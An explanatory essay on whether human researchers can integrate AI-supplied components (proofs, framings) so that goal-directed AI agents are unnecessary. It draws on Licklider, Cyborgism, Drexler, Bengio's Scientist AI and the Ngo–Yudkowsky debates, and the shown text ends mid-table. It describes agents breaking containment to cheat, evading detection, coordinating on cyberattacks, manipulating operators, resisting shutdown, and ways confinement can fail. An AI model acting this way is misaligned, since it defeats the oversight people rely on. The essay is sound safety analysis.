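# Human researchers as the integrating mind for work supplied by AI

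## What does it mean for a person to be the integrating mind?

In research that people and AI systems carry out together, the integrating mind is whoever keeps the whole problem in mind, sees how its parts affect each other and decides what the result is. Until recently this was always a person, or a few people who talked to each other a lot. AI systems can now supply proofs, calculations, literature surveys and proposals for how to set up a problem, and either a person or an AI system could put these together. The question of who does this comes up most in AI safety, the field concerned with keeping powerful AI systems from doing harm. Some AI safety researchers think that an AI able to integrate work on the hardest problems would also be dangerous. If they are right, it matters a good deal whether a person could do it instead.

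### Three kinds of work

Much of the labour in solving a hard problem goes into supplying components, such as calculations, literature surveys, and lemmas (smaller results used to prove a larger one). A component is a bounded piece of work that a person or an AI can finish alone, given little more than a clear statement of the task.

Choosing the framing means deciding which concepts and definitions to use in stating the problem. This choice matters because a problem that looks hopeless in one framing can be routine in another.

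Integrating is harder to define because it leaves little written trace. It includes keeping the goal in mind while working on a means to it, noticing when a change in one part alters another, and judging when the whole is done, which is different from every part being done.

Integrating the work also involves dropping lines of attack. A researcher commenting on Karnofsky's *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty* described trying for several weeks to show that a certain probability distribution had to take a specific form, then becoming convinced that it didn't. The researcher then backed up and asked what the result had been for. Someone given only the task "show that it takes this form" could report the failure but would have no larger goal to return to. The researcher added that the same thing happens over hours or even minutes.

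People disagree about how much of research is integration. According to a comment on Karnofsky's piece, Soares sees the bottleneck as noticing where a model is wrong and letting go of it. The commenter thinks the slow part is finding useful, correct pieces of a model among an enormous number of possibilities, and that replacing the wrong parts is fairly fast after that. In the commenter's view, integration is still necessary, but an integrator would spend most of the time waiting for good components and framings, which an AI might supply.

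### A theorem in five lemmas

A small example shows where integrating comes in. Take the infinite sum cos(x) + cos(2x)/4 + cos(3x)/9 + …, whose nth term is cos(nx)/n². The theorem is that this sum equals zero for some x between 0 and π. Say that a sequence of functions "settles on" a limit if, at each point x taken separately, the values get as close as one likes to the limit's value there. A mathematician might then split the proof like this:

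1. The sums of the first N terms settle on some function f as N grows.
2. If functions settle on a limit, and each of them is at least 3/4 at x = 0 and at most −3/4 at x = π, then the same holds for the limit.
3. The sum of the first N terms is always continuous (its graph has no jumps), at least 3/4 at 0 and at most −3/4 at π.
4. If continuous functions settle on a limit, the limit is continuous.
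5. A continuous function that is positive at 0 and negative at π equals zero somewhere in between.

Suppose five workers, human or machine, take one lemma each, and the worker on Lemma 4 returns a counterexample. The functions (x/π)^N are all continuous on the interval from 0 to π, but as N grows they converge to a discontinuous function that is 1 at π and 0 everywhere else.

The worker on lemma 4 might now look for a true statement to replace it, and could find the theorem that a limit of continuous functions must still be continuous at some points. This theorem is harder to prove than anything else on the list, but it is useless here. Lemma 5 needs continuity at every point, and a worker who has seen only lemma 4 has no way of knowing that.

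The repair that works is to change the definition of "settles on" so that the largest gap between the functions and their limit, taken over the whole interval, must shrink to zero (mathematicians call this uniform convergence). Lemma 4 is then true, but lemmas 1 and 2 use the same definition, so someone has to recheck them. Lemma 2 still holds because it only assumes that functions settle, and functions that settle under the new definition also settle under the old one. Lemma 1 concludes that the sums settle, which is now a stronger claim than its old proof established, so it needs a new proof. A cosine is never larger than 1 in size, so the terms after the Nth add up to less than 1/N at every x, which is enough. Lemmas 3 and 5 don't mention settling, and the theorem now follows.

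Most of these steps don't require seeing the whole proof. A worker with a single lemma could find the counterexample, prove the new lemma 4, or, once told what to prove, prove the new lemma 1. An outsider could even propose uniform convergence as a framing. But deciding to change the definition rather than the conclusion of lemma 4 requires seeing the whole proof, because the choice depends on what lemma 5 requires and what changes lemmas 1 and 2 can accommodate.

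Software can do some of the bookkeeping. A formal proof is written in a language precise enough for a computer to check every step, and Lean is the best known of these languages. If the five lemmas had been in Lean, changing the definition would have made the old proof of lemma 1 fail the check immediately. The proof of lemma 2 would probably have failed too, until someone added a line deriving the old property from the new one. Nobody would have had to remember which lemmas depended on which. But the check doesn't help people decide whether to change the definition or whether the final theorem is the one they wanted.

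Most research has no such check. In a 2021 debate about AI risk, the researchers Ngo and Yudkowsky agreed that science is trickier than theorem-proving partly because people have to read and judge the solutions. Yudkowsky added that a scientist also has to form hypotheses about the real world and, often, design experiments to distinguish between them.

### Telling who is integrating

Author lists are a poor guide to who did the integrating, but an observer could check who can explain why the parts fit together, who notices when two parts conflict, and who can repair the whole when a part fails, rather than just patch that part. In the example, the person who can explain the fit can say that the stronger definition is there because lemma 5 needs continuity everywhere, and can answer a follow-up question without looking it up.

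Each of these abilities can exist without the others. A good lecturer can explain a proof that somebody else put together, and Lean can catch certain conflicts with no person involved. Of the three, repair is probably the best evidence that a person is the integrating mind, since it is hard to do without knowing what each part is for.

Someone who only approves finished work might read an AI's complete proof, find no mistake and sign off. By then, all the choices about which definition to change have been made. The approver may have learned enough to explain the result, but may well be stuck if a lemma in the proof later turns out to be false. Joe Carlsmith's essay *Can we safely automate alignment research* discusses arrangements like this, in which people mainly evaluate what AI systems produce. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about research that resembles ordinary empirical science, because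 people have a decent record of evaluating it. He is less optimistic about conceptual research, which people evaluate largely by thinking about it, a method he considers comparatively weak.

A person can also take part only at the start, by setting the topic and leaving the rest to AI. *Cyborgism*, an essay on using language models to extend a researcher's own thinking, borrows the word "genie" for an AI that takes an order, carries it out and waits for the next one. Someone giving orders to a genie supplies the goal and perhaps a first framing, but the AI makes the later decisions that depend on that goal, such as deciding that a definition has to change.

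The integrator doesn't have to produce the components, or even enjoy that kind of work. A mathematician who takes lemma 3 from a machine and never reproves it can still pass all three tests.

### Licklider and Engelbart

The idea of dividing intellectual work this way goes back to the early days of computing. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, the American psychologist Licklider (1960) started from a log he had kept of his working hours in 1957. He had spent about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time getting into a position to think. At one point he needed to compare six experiments on how intelligible speech is against background noise, but no two experimenters had defined the speech-to-noise ratio in the same way. It took several hours of calculation to make the results comparable, after which he could see the answer in a few seconds.

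Licklider wanted the machine to take over those hours. People would set the goals, form the hypotheses, choose the criteria, evaluate the results and handle the rare situations that no program covered. The computer would turn hypotheses into models, test them against data, run simulations and draw the graphs. It would also help to recognise what was relevant, but with "a clearly secondary status". In the terms used here, that leaves framing and integrating almost entirely to the person.

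Licklider contrasted this with large automated systems, which he suggested calling "humanly extended machines", where the remaining people do whatever proved infeasible to automate. These systems show that a human can be in the loop without integrating anything. He conceded that machines alone would eventually dominate thinking, and guessed that people might have 15 years of working in symbiosis with computers before then, though he allowed that it could be 10 or 500.

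In *Augmenting Human Intellect*, Engelbart (1962) imagined an architect working at a screen with a computer as his "clerk". The architect thinks up the layouts, tries them on the hillside and changes his mind. The computer draws the views, looks things up and calculates, for instance, that one window will throw glare onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings, and the architect decides what to do about it.

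Engelbart, an engineer, called the part of work that organises the rest the "executive capability", and included planning, selecting and supervising in it. He left the roles of policy maker, goal setter and supervisor, among others, to the person. But he also thought that in complex work the executive part might be harder than the work it directs, and unlike Licklider he put a lot of effort into getting the computer to help with it. The computer would store the structure of the user's ideas, show whichever view the user needed, and detect some inconsistencies, much as Lean does for a proof. This was meant to build up the person's own understanding until it "puts the human up where he can see what is going on". On Engelbart's account, then, a person can still do the integrating with a machine's help.

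### The argument behind the question

The present interest in keeping a person at the centre comes from a worry about AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal over many steps and choose their own actions with little human direction. Licklider and Engelbart did not do it out of fear of the machine. The present worry is about the goal-directed search that happens inside such a system. Yudkowsky described this as looking for inputs whose results in the world score highly on some measure. A cat does a modest version when it finds the movements that end with a caught mouse, wherever the mouse starts. Yudkowsky pointed out that mathematicians do it too, since they prove smaller theorems in order to reach larger ones.

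Karnofsky, who co-founded the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, set out a version of the argument after a long exchange with Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In this version, breakthrough research reaches a point where no plan or past example supplies the next step. Habits such as forming "a comprehensive picture of the problem", widening one's options and clearing obstacles help at that point. These habits serve nearly any goal, and in a capable AI they could extend to gathering resources and avoiding being switched off. Breakthroughs therefore need an integrated mind, and an AI with such a mind would pursue goals, so an AI useful for breakthroughs would also be dangerous. Soares broadly endorsed the summary and put his confidence at around 85 per cent. Karnofsky thinks the danger is possible but much less likely under at least some ways of training an AI. Ngo found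 it plausible that an AI could understand the world better than people do while being less of an agent.

Under the proposed escape, breakthroughs still need an integrated mind, but that mind can be human. The AI supplies components and candidate framings, and the person supplies the goal, the sense of how the parts fit and the decision about what to try next. Yudkowsky's own comments in 2021 are compatible with this. He thought it might be possible to build a mathematician that worked largely by pattern recognition, as the language model GPT-3 did, but that it would need an outer framework to direct its search. He had in mind something like AlphaZero, the game-playing program that looks ahead through possible moves. A researcher could be that framework instead, if direction is all the components lack.

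## Why might a human integrator make an integrated AI agent unnecessary?

A person can supply the direction only if an AI can do the rest of the work very well without a direction of its own. Richard Ngo argued in his 2021 debate with Yudkowsky that such AIs were likely, at least for a while, because of how developers train AI systems.

### Understanding without goals

Ngo based his forecast on AI's record up to that point. Chess had once seemed to require the full range of human reasoning, but a program with almost no other use mastered it. Systems far less general than people had expected then mastered Go, StarCraft and protein folding. Ngo expected this pattern to continue until AI was better than people at proving theorems, programming and many kinds of science, probably before it became extremely good at seeking power.

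Ngo reasoned that training develops the abilities that improve a system's score and is unlikely to develop others. A system trained to answer questions or prove theorems doesn't score higher by caring what happens to its answers or proofs afterwards. Ngo imagined an AI that had learned to run experiments lasting a few hours or days. It might be excellent at finding patterns in the data but lose track of what it was doing if left running for a month, because long-term memory had never improved its score. He also didn't expect a system to develop self-awareness without strong pressure in that direction.

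Ngo argued that humans are a misleading guide to AI. Evolution selected people for surviving in a harsh world and competing in groups, and hardly at all for doing science, so our intelligence came with ambition. He compared a question-answering AI to a chimpanzee. Chimps have fairly general intelligence, but it is very hard to get them to apply it to science because they didn't evolve to use it that way. An AI that had only answered questions might find it similarly hard to use its intelligence to influence the world.

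GPT-3 was some evidence that the ability to reason can be separated from the ability to pursue goals, since it could do a range of reasoning tasks but hardly pursued any goals. Ngo said he would have been much less optimistic if language models had learned to reason only after training in complex environments where they had to act. Yudkowsky doubted that the two abilities could be separated so easily.

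Developers can train a model to predict text, reward it for finishing bounded tasks, or reward it for reaching long-term goals in rich environments. Ngo attributed most of his probability of catastrophe to the third kind of training, which he thought was a long way off because feedback from the real world is so slow. His optimism therefore applies to an AI only as long as its developers avoid that kind of training.

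### Cyborgism and Loom

Ngo mostly asked what an AI could be like. In *Cyborgism*, NicholasKees and janus (2023) asked how a researcher should work with the AI that already existed. They had in mind base models, which are trained only to predict how a text continues, not to act as assistants or agents.

Base models lack several things that a research assistant needs. They have no goal to keep a text on course, so a small change early on can completely change the rest. They become less coherent over long documents, partly because they can process only a limited amount of text at once and partly because their own output serves as evidence about what comes next. For example, one wrong answer makes another more likely. They aren't grounded in the present, so they can't give today's date unless it is in the prompt. Their quality also varies widely between attempts.

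AI companies treat these as faults to train away. NicholasKees and janus saw them as the pieces missing from a dangerous autonomous agent, so each repair would bring that agent closer. They also expected very little benefit from the repairs, because a model makes a poor assistant until the faults are gone, and by then an agent that could threaten everyone is probably close.

The proposal was to leave the model unchanged and have the researcher supply what it lacks: a goal, memory of earlier work, knowledge of what is real, and the judgment to discard bad attempts. Some of the model's faults then become useful. Because it starts from nothing each time, it can take a fresh approach to a problem, which is difficult for someone who has been stuck on it for a month. It will also readily reason from an assumption that everyone knows to be false. Uneven quality is a serious problem for a company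 selling a chatbot, but a researcher who reads twenty attempts and keeps one cares mainly about the best of them.

Loom, a program janus wrote, is their main example of a tool for this. The user gives the model some text and asks for several continuations, which Loom shows as branches of a tree. The user picks a branch, may edit a few words, asks for more continuations from there, and drops the branches that go wrong. Janus usually generated fewer than five continuations at a time but sometimes more than a hundred, and rarely went further than a paragraph before choosing again. The largest tree was about 10,000 pages long, and its longest branch was about 300.

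Janus wrote very little of this by hand. Choosing one of eight continuations adds only three bits of information, since 8 is 2³. But someone who makes a hundred such choices in a row selects one of 2³⁰⁰ possible paths, or about 10⁹⁰. A person can therefore steer a long text quite closely without writing it, although every option comes from the model.

In the earlier five-lemma example, a researcher who had just seen lemma 4 fail might ask a model for thirty continuations of "A better definition would be". Most would be useless, but the researcher would know that lemma 5 needs continuity everywhere and would keep the one that proposes uniform convergence. The model could supply that continuation without having the goal of proving the theorem.

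*Cyborgism* acknowledges that there was little evidence that this way of working speeds up research. Janus found GPT-3 too weak to help much directly with alignment research, but useful for exploring framings, naming concepts, drafting posts and, above all, learning how language models behave.

### Why not an oracle?

Two obvious alternatives are an oracle, which answers questions and then waits, and the order-taking "genie" mentioned earlier. NicholasKees and janus rejected both. A genie needs every skill that an agent needs, and differs only in stopping when the order is done. A good oracle also needs the same missing pieces, because it has to try to answer correctly, break a question into smaller ones without getting lost, know the current state of the world and avoid frequent mistakes.

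The objection to building an oracle is that anyone doing so would be doing most of the work of building an agent. This argument concerns the side effects of research and leaves open whether a finished oracle would be safe. It has lost much of its force since 2023, because companies built the agents anyway. A researcher who avoids working on oracles today does little to slow the development of agents.

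Another of their worries has held up better. They compared an AI tool to a missile. Better fins and aiming improve its accuracy up to a point, but the big improvement comes from letting the missile steer itself. Tools for thinking may be similar, with each gain in usefulness requiring people to hand over a bit more of the steering. They also saw that people would be tempted to record how a skilled user steers a model and then train a model to do it.

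### Bounded services

Eric Drexler's report *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) proposes avoiding the need for an AI agent by dividing the work among a large collection of AI services. Each service does a bounded task with bounded time and resources, then delivers a result. One might translate, while another designs a part or checks a proof. Other services could develop new AI by proposing designs, training them and testing the results. Together, the services could do anything a general AI could do, including adding new services, without any one system having a long-term goal in the world. For large decisions, some services would propose plans, others would criticise them, and people would choose.

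Drexler's services are components in the sense used here, so his model shows how very capable components might exist without an integrated AI agent. It offers much less guidance on who should integrate them. A researcher could do it, but so could a company or software, and using software would raise the worry about agents again.

### An AI that explains and doesn't act

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio thinks that imitating people is the wrong way to get an AI without goals. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) pointed out that people wrote the text language models learn from, and people have goals. A model that is good at predicting what a schemer would write will, given the right prompt, write it. This complicates cyborgism, because even if a base model has no goal that lasts from one document to the next, it may still act one out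 within a document, and the person using Loom has to notice.

Their alternative, Scientist AI, has two parts. One proposes theories that would explain the data, and the other uses those theories to give the probability that an answer to a question is true. Suppose the data includes the sentence "AI will never surpass humans". A language model learns that people write such things, whereas Scientist AI would record that somebody wrote it and separately estimate whether it is true. In *Introducing LawZero*, Bengio compares this to a psychologist, who can study a sociopath without behaving like one.

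Bengio and colleagues think an AI is dangerous as an agent only if it combines intelligence, goals and ways of acting on the world. Scientist AI would have the intelligence but no goals, and could act only by giving probabilities. Each question also has a single correct probability, given the data and the starting assumptions. A perfectly trained system therefore could not choose an answer for its effect on the reader, though any real system will only come close to this.

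The first use they list is helping human scientists, and they argue that good probabilities are enough for designing experiments as well as for judging hypotheses. They also warn that someone could turn the system into an agent by asking it how to reach a goal, doing what it recommends, reporting what happened and asking again. A researcher can easily slip into this by asking what to try next and always doing it. The researcher is then no longer integrating, and the two together form an agent in which the system chooses the actions and the person carries them out.

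### Progress in 2026

In June 2025 Bengio launched LawZero, a nonprofit, to build Scientist AI with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* In January 2026 he told Fortune (2026) that the work had left him "very confident" that people can build AI without hidden goals.

The main advance came in July, when Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, set out a mathematical safety argument for the Predictor, the part that assigns probabilities. The argument puts two main requirements on training. The data must distinguish "this person claimed X" from "X is true", and the real-world effects of the Predictor's answers must not affect which Predictor the training selects. Ordinary assistants break the second requirement because their developers train them to please users. LawZero's *The Case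 for Scientist AI* attributes flattery and unintended goals to that training.

Even a well-designed training process might produce a dangerous Predictor by accident, so the central theorem puts a limit on the chance of that. Take all the Predictors that training could produce and group them by how well they score on the training objective. Let R be the largest share of dangerous ones in any group before training has favoured some over others, and let C be the most that training can multiply that share. Then:

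chance of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny because the Predictor also screens its own answers for harm before their release. To cause a serious harm, it would have to wrongly judge many answers safe, with errors that fit together. Suppose this takes 20 errors, and a randomly chosen Predictor makes each one with probability 1 in 10. If the errors are independent, R is about 1 in 10²⁰. Even if training multiplied that by a million, the chance would be 1 in 10¹⁴. They expect C to stay small because training gets no signal about consequences, so it does not directly favour the dangerous Predictors.

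These numbers are only illustrative and depend heavily on the errors being independent. A single flaw that caused all 20 wrong all-clears at once would make R far larger. Bengio and colleagues also acknowledge that they give requirements for sorting claims from facts but no finished method. They acknowledge too that their guarantee covers goals that arise inside the Predictor, but not honest mistakes, misuse or any agent that somebody builds around it.

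Still, the design comes close to what a human integrator would want. Besides the Predictor, it has an Explainer that generates intermediate statements, such as the steps of a proof sketch. The Predictor then gives each statement a probability. A researcher could ask for ways to repair lemma 4 and get several, each with an honest estimate of its probability.

Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for the 80,000 Hours podcast, reports that Bengio now thinks the same Predictor could become a capable agent and keep its safety guarantees. If Bengio is right, an integrated AI agent need not be dangerous, and safety would no longer be a reason for a person to do the integrating. Critics reply that the approach may be less reliable in practice and could arrive too late to matter.

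### What the case needs

These proposals differ a lot, but the case for a human integrator needs the same three things whichever of them supplies the components:

- The components have no goals of their own that could shape what they hand over.
- The person really integrates, and doesn't just approve or pass on what the AI produces.
- The person and the components together are powerful enough to solve the problems that would otherwise call for an integrated AI agent.

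In 2023, the weakness of this approach was that the AI components were not capable enough. GPT-3 had little tendency to pursue ambitious goals, but by janus's own account it was not much direct help either. The components are now far more capable, but much of that capability comes from training them to carry out long tasks by themselves, which is uncomfortably close to the training that worried Ngo.

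For the strongest models, then, nobody can assume that the components have no goals of their own. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026), Bengio describes recent incidents in which agents broke out of their containment to cheat on tasks and tried to avoid detection. Some coordinated towards goals that nobody had given them, such as launching cyberattacks. A researcher can still work with base models and proof checkers, but gives up a good deal of power by doing so. Scientist AI is supposed to provide that power without having goals of its own, if LawZero can build it at the same level of ability as the strongest models.

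Whether the researcher really does the integrating depends more on their habits than on the model. A researcher can keep hold of the problem while using an agent, but this takes some discipline because the agent will go on to the next step without being asked. Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026), in *AI as Part of Self*, warn about "unstructured delegation", in which people hand over the weighing of evidence along with the routine work and gradually get worse at spotting errors. This is a position paper, so the claim is better read as a warning than as a measured effect.

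Strong AI components make the combined system more powerful, though the human integrator may also slow them down. But the strongest models are the least likely to be free of goals.

### Giving an agent one bounded task

Many researchers will want to use the strongest models anyway. One compromise is to give an agent a single component to work on. For example, a researcher could give an agent lemma 1 and the new definition, and ask for a proof in Lean. The agent would run on a computer with no network connection, stop after an hour and keep no memory of the job. Bengio and colleagues suggested such limits in 2025, including narrow knowledge, few possible actions and a short planning horizon.

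This keeps much of the benefit. The researcher still has the theorem in mind and knows why the definition changed, and the agent has little time or opportunity to do anything beyond its task. If the Lean statement is the one the researcher meant, Lean will reject an invalid proof however the agent arrived at it.

But the computer and the time limit restrain the agent far more than the wording of the task does, since the agents in Bengio's account also had assigned tasks. A base model or Scientist AI is meant to be safe because it has no goals to pursue, while a confined agent is safe only as long as the confinement works. That confinement is incomplete, because even without a network connection the agent can affect the world through the researcher who reads its output.

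Splitting the work among separate runs helps somewhat, because a harmful plan spread over several lemmas would require cooperation between runs that share no memory. But the runs would all be copies of the same model, and might be inclined to act the same way without communicating. The 20 all-clears have the same weakness, since one shared flaw invalidates the calculation.

How much this matters depends on what the agent returns. A checked proof of lemma 1 gives the agent almost no influence over the rest of the work. A new framing could give it far more, because no program can check whether the framing is good, and the researcher may spend the next year working within it.

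## Can goal-directed search sit inside the components?

A confined agent can still affect the world through the researcher who reads its output. Yudkowsky made a similar argument to Ngo in 2021, which he meant to apply even to an AI with no desires of its own. If he is right, a person could do all the integrating and still release something dangerous, because a component had already done the dangerous part of the work.

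### The relay objection

In his debate with Yudkowsky, Ngo suggested an AI that makes plans but only writes them down for people to read. Yudkowsky asked how the AI would choose which plans to write down, and why it mattered that people stood between its output and the world. His example was a superintelligent AI that designs microscopic machines and gives its designs as strings of DNA, which a laboratory can turn into proteins. The laboratory would make the same proteins whether the AI sent the strings directly or a person read them and retyped them into an email.

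Written out as premises, the objection is roughly this:

1. Some problems are so hard that solving them takes a plan that reaches its goal despite obstacles nobody foresaw.
2. Such a plan has to come from a strong search over possible actions and the outcomes they lead to.
3. A strong search is dangerous unless it scores outcomes the way people would want, and nobody knows how to guarantee that.
4. A plan has the same effects whether a person or a machine carries it out.
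5. Therefore, having a person pass the plan on doesn't make it safe.

"Plan" has a broad meaning here that includes the DNA string, because the AI chose the string for its effects. Yudkowsky asked people not to summarise replies like these as his main argument, since he had tailored them to Ngo's questions. He also meant them as claims about what happens by default, and accepted that someone might find a way around them.

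The second premise doesn't require a mind. Yudkowsky described a malfunctioning time machine that emits whatever output will in fact lead to more paperclips. It has no beliefs or wishes, but it will emit an output that kills its operators if killing them leads to more paperclips.

Soares, who moderated the debate, gave a more ordinary example in his notes. Suppose a plan for getting rich by founding a startup works almost every time, whoever the competitors are. The plan must then contain general methods for dealing with competitors, perhaps including very good ways to analyse their psychology and exploit their weaknesses. Soares finds such a plan scary regardless of who or what wrote it. He added that an AI and a person who keep revising a plan together are still following a plan in this sense if what they do works.

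That last remark applies to centaur research, but it is a less serious problem than it sounds. A researcher with a goal and good helpers is searching for ways to reach that goal. The worry is about a search whose target the researcher didn't choose and can't see. The researcher and helpers together can be goal-directed without any single component doing much of that kind of search.

A human integrator has most reason to dispute premise 4. It is true of a typist, but someone who understands a plan can change it or refuse to carry it out. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, made a similar argument in a November 2021 discussion with Yudkowsky. He argued that if an AI only states its plans, a plan can cause a catastrophe only if it is too complicated for the people carrying it out to realise where it leads. Shah thought this might raise the level of intelligence at which AI becomes deadly,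 possibly by enough to matter.

Yudkowsky didn't think it helped much. He expected that people wouldn't be able to check any plan powerful enough to save the world, such as megabytes of instructions for placing trillions of atoms. A plan too weak to have an effect that large would be safe, but he compared an AI that produces only such weak plans to a rock.

So the objection is strongest where the person can't follow what they are passing on. In the five-lemma example, a model might suggest uniform convergence, and the researcher can work out how that affects each lemma before using it, but nobody can work out the effects of a long DNA string for an unfamiliar protein in the same way.

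### A planner for imaginary problems

Ngo next proposed a planner that solves only hypothetical problems. Given a goal and an imagined situation, it returns a plan that would reach the goal in that situation. Ngo accepted that the plans would be goal-directed, but he distinguished producing such plans from choosing one's own outputs to bring something about in the real world.

Yudkowsky agreed that such a planner could exist and would be less dangerous, though still dangerous. He doubted that training on hypothetical problems would reliably produce it, since evolution selected people for passing on their genes and produced people who mostly care about other things. He also pointed out that a plan that would kill or corrupt the operators in the imagined situation might do the same to the real ones.

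Yudkowsky's other reply was that very little separates the two systems. If someone typed in a description of the real world as the planner's "hypothetical" situation, it would become the dangerous planner that Ngo wanted to avoid, with no change to its internals. Yudkowsky called the dangerous planner "only one line of outer shell command away".

Ngo then asked whether training could get an AI to spend 99 per cent of its time on the problem and 1 per cent on manipulating the people who would carry out the plan. He thought this more likely if the AI could give only a short, high-level description. Yudkowsky answered that 1 per cent would be lethal in an AI designing nanomachines. On short descriptions, he gave the example of a one-line program that prints "Hey Richard, go save the world!" The program is perfectly safe but useless, because no hard thinking went into it. In his view, the danger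 depends on how hard the plan was to find, and even a short plan can be very hard to find.

I think Yudkowsky is right that the hypothetical planner gives little protection to someone with a practical problem, because they will describe the real situation to get a useful answer.

 

In mathematics, by contrast, the researcher loses nothing by keeping a question about five lemmas hypothetical, because it doesn't depend on any fact about the actual world.

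### The ABC exception

Yudkowsky made an exception for one kind of mathematical work. He imagined aliens offering a safe superintelligence in exchange for a machine-readable proof of the ABC conjecture, which concerns the prime factors of whole numbers a, b and c where a + b = c. He thought such a proof was only mildly out of human reach. A system might find it by practising against itself to memorise an enormous number of fairly shallow patterns, then searching very deeply, without ever understanding mathematics as well as people do. He wasn't sure this would work, but nothing in his model of intelligence ruled it out. If a proof alone could save the world, he said, that would immediately become the obvious line of research.

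Theorem proving is an easier case because people fix the theorem in advance and a computer checks the proof. Nobody has to understand the proof, so training needn't reward the system for persuading a reader. The search also doesn't need a model of the physical world or the people in it.

Ngo had in mind a more ambitious system, one that understands mathematics more deeply than people do, and this worried Yudkowsky more. People prove theorems with abilities that evolved for chipping handaxes and dealing with other people, and he thought that equally deep abilities in an AI could carry over from mathematics to physical and social tasks. He compared this to training a system to drive red cars, which would bring it very close to being able to drive blue ones even if it had never driven one.

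### Why alignment research is harder to make safe

Yudkowsky didn't think the exception extended to alignment research. He and Ngo had already said that science is trickier than proof because it involves hypotheses about the real world, experiments and human judges. Each of these adds something that the ABC case leaves out.

An AI that forms hypotheses about the world has to model the world, which includes people and the AI itself. To design an experiment, it has to find a setup whose outcome depends on which hypothesis is true, so it is already searching over actions and their effects. If people judge the answers, training reinforces answers they approve of, which may not be the correct ones. Yudkowsky thought solving alignment would also require an AI to write AI code and model human psychology in great detail. He considered both more dangerous than designing nanomachines.

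He accepted that intermediate cases exist. An AI might study only observations it had no part in producing, such as data from a particle collider that people built and ran. He called this "more dangerous than math but maybe less dangerous than active science", but couldn't think of a way to save the world with it.

Ngo thought that the ability to reason about affecting the world came in degrees, and that good science needed much less of it than running a company. Yudkowsky replied that the underlying ability mattered more than how much it was used. He said that asking people in the 16th century for one mRNA vaccine isn't much different from asking them for a hundred million.

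Shah later tried to describe some useful work in between. An AI could label the parts of another neural network in terms people understand, trace how those parts work together, and rewrite the network as readable code. It could also search for inputs that make the network behave badly. Shah thought an AI could be very good at connecting the inside of a network to human concepts without being very general or goal-directed.

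Yudkowsky replied that these examples wouldn't be enough. He had thought of similar ideas himself, but expected that a better view inside an AI would mostly give people stronger evidence that it was planning to kill them, with no way to make it stop. So he and Shah disagreed more about how useful this kind of component would be than about whether it was safe.

### Does research that matters need instrumental goals?

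Karnofsky and Soares examined the same question through an imagined training process, which Karnofsky published in 2023. Karnofsky chose a process he considered relatively safe. It starts with a model about a thousand times larger than GPT-3, trained to predict text until it can do the work of a top alignment researcher. Around ten rounds of further training then point it towards acting exactly like one particular researcher, here called Alice.

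At first the model can improve its predictions by learning simple facts, such as that Alice usually examines another neuron after finishing one. Eventually she has decoded them all and has to work out how they fit together. Nothing in her earlier steps indicates what comes next. Soares thinks the model can then pick up the habits that Alice relies on, such as asking what she is trying to achieve, gaining options and removing obstacles. If it doesn't, he expects it to wander, perhaps decoding the first neuron again or writing a lot of words that lead nowhere.

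These habits are instrumental goals, aims that help with almost any final goal. Soares is particularly concerned about reflection. A researcher often has to ask what the work is for, and it is hard to align a research agenda with one's larger goals without also reconsidering those goals. A person may decide that they never really cared about X, only about Y. An AI that does the same could end up with a goal that nobody intended. Soares had in mind an AI that develops new concepts and ways of thinking, as people do during research, not one that rewrites its own source code.

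He also expects the useful habits to persist in unfamiliar situations better than the safe habits do. If an AI is bad at gaining options, it can notice that it isn't gaining any and correct itself. If it has learned a slightly wrong version of "don't do terrible things", it has no similar way to correct the error. Training on Alice's behaviour may not teach the right version, either. Alice doesn't murder people for their money, but neither would someone who secretly wanted to turn the world into paperclips, because murder would be a bad way to achieve that.

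Karnofsky doubted both parts of this. He thought a realistic amount of training might be enough to make an AI avoid obviously terrible actions, a much less demanding goal than teaching it everything people value. He could also imagine a system that was "dumb in many ways", with little tendency to reflect on its goals, doing extremely good alignment research. As he pictured it, creative intellectual work didn't require the moves that Soares described. He also thought that several machine learning researchers with whom he had discussed related ideas had understood the intuition and rejected it, though he was very unsure of this.

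Much of Soares's confidence came from playing out arguments in his head. He would imagine a way for the AI to go wrong, then some training data that would have prevented it, then another way to go wrong. This is a reasonable way to find problems but difficult for anyone else to check. Karnofsky wasn't convinced, but he came away with a plausible reason he hadn't considered for why alignment could turn out to be very hard.

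Karnofsky and Soares discussed what might change their minds. Karnofsky suggested that Soares should reconsider if AIs trained in roughly the usual way became the main contributors to good alignment papers while still seeming silly in important respects and showing few signs of reflection. Karnofsky would move towards Soares's view if AIs were often lead authors of papers as interesting as those in *Nature* or *Science* but did nothing comparable in alignment. Soares was less optimistic about getting a clear signal, because he thought many people had high hopes for alignment work he considered obviously hopeless.

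### Too weak or too dangerous

Soares put the dilemma most clearly in an imagined conversation with Eric Drexler, whose bounded AI services came up earlier. He warned that he might be misrepresenting the real Drexler. If engineers split an AI into separate services, he argued, either the services lack what is central to intelligence and don't matter, or one of them has enough general intelligence to raise the whole alignment problem.

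A human integrator faces a similar dilemma. If a component has already done the integration, the person only relays the result; otherwise, the work is limited by how much the person can integrate. A reviewer of Karnofsky's piece wrote that an imitation of a researcher might likewise be too good to be safe or too bad to be useful, and that it wasn't clear whether there was anything in between.

But the second possibility only sets a limit, and that limit may be quite high. Ngo suggested that people who fill in the gaps could help less general AIs achieve a lot more. A person who can't prove lemma 1 may still know exactly what to do with its proof. How much people can add this way depends on how much of a problem one person can hold in mind.

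The answer also depends on what the components are for. In the 2021 discussions, Yudkowsky was looking for a "pivotal act", something powerful enough to stop others from destroying the world with AI in the months or years after the first general AI. His illustration was tiny machines that melt all the world's advanced computer chips. Almost any safe component looks irrelevant to an act that powerful. A researcher who wants to understand why a training method fails needs much less, and Shah's three examples might help a great deal.

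Soares's separate answer to this was that less restricted AIs would probably end the world before people with narrow tools could save it. That is a serious objection to relying on centaur research to prevent catastrophe, but it doesn't show that useful components must be dangerous.

### Ranking the components

The two sides' distinctions suggest an order of danger for the components, though neither side ranked them all. The table starts with the components that need the least search over real-world outcomes.

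| Component | What the AI has to find | Real-world outcomes it has to predict |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | Steps that a proof checker will accept | None |
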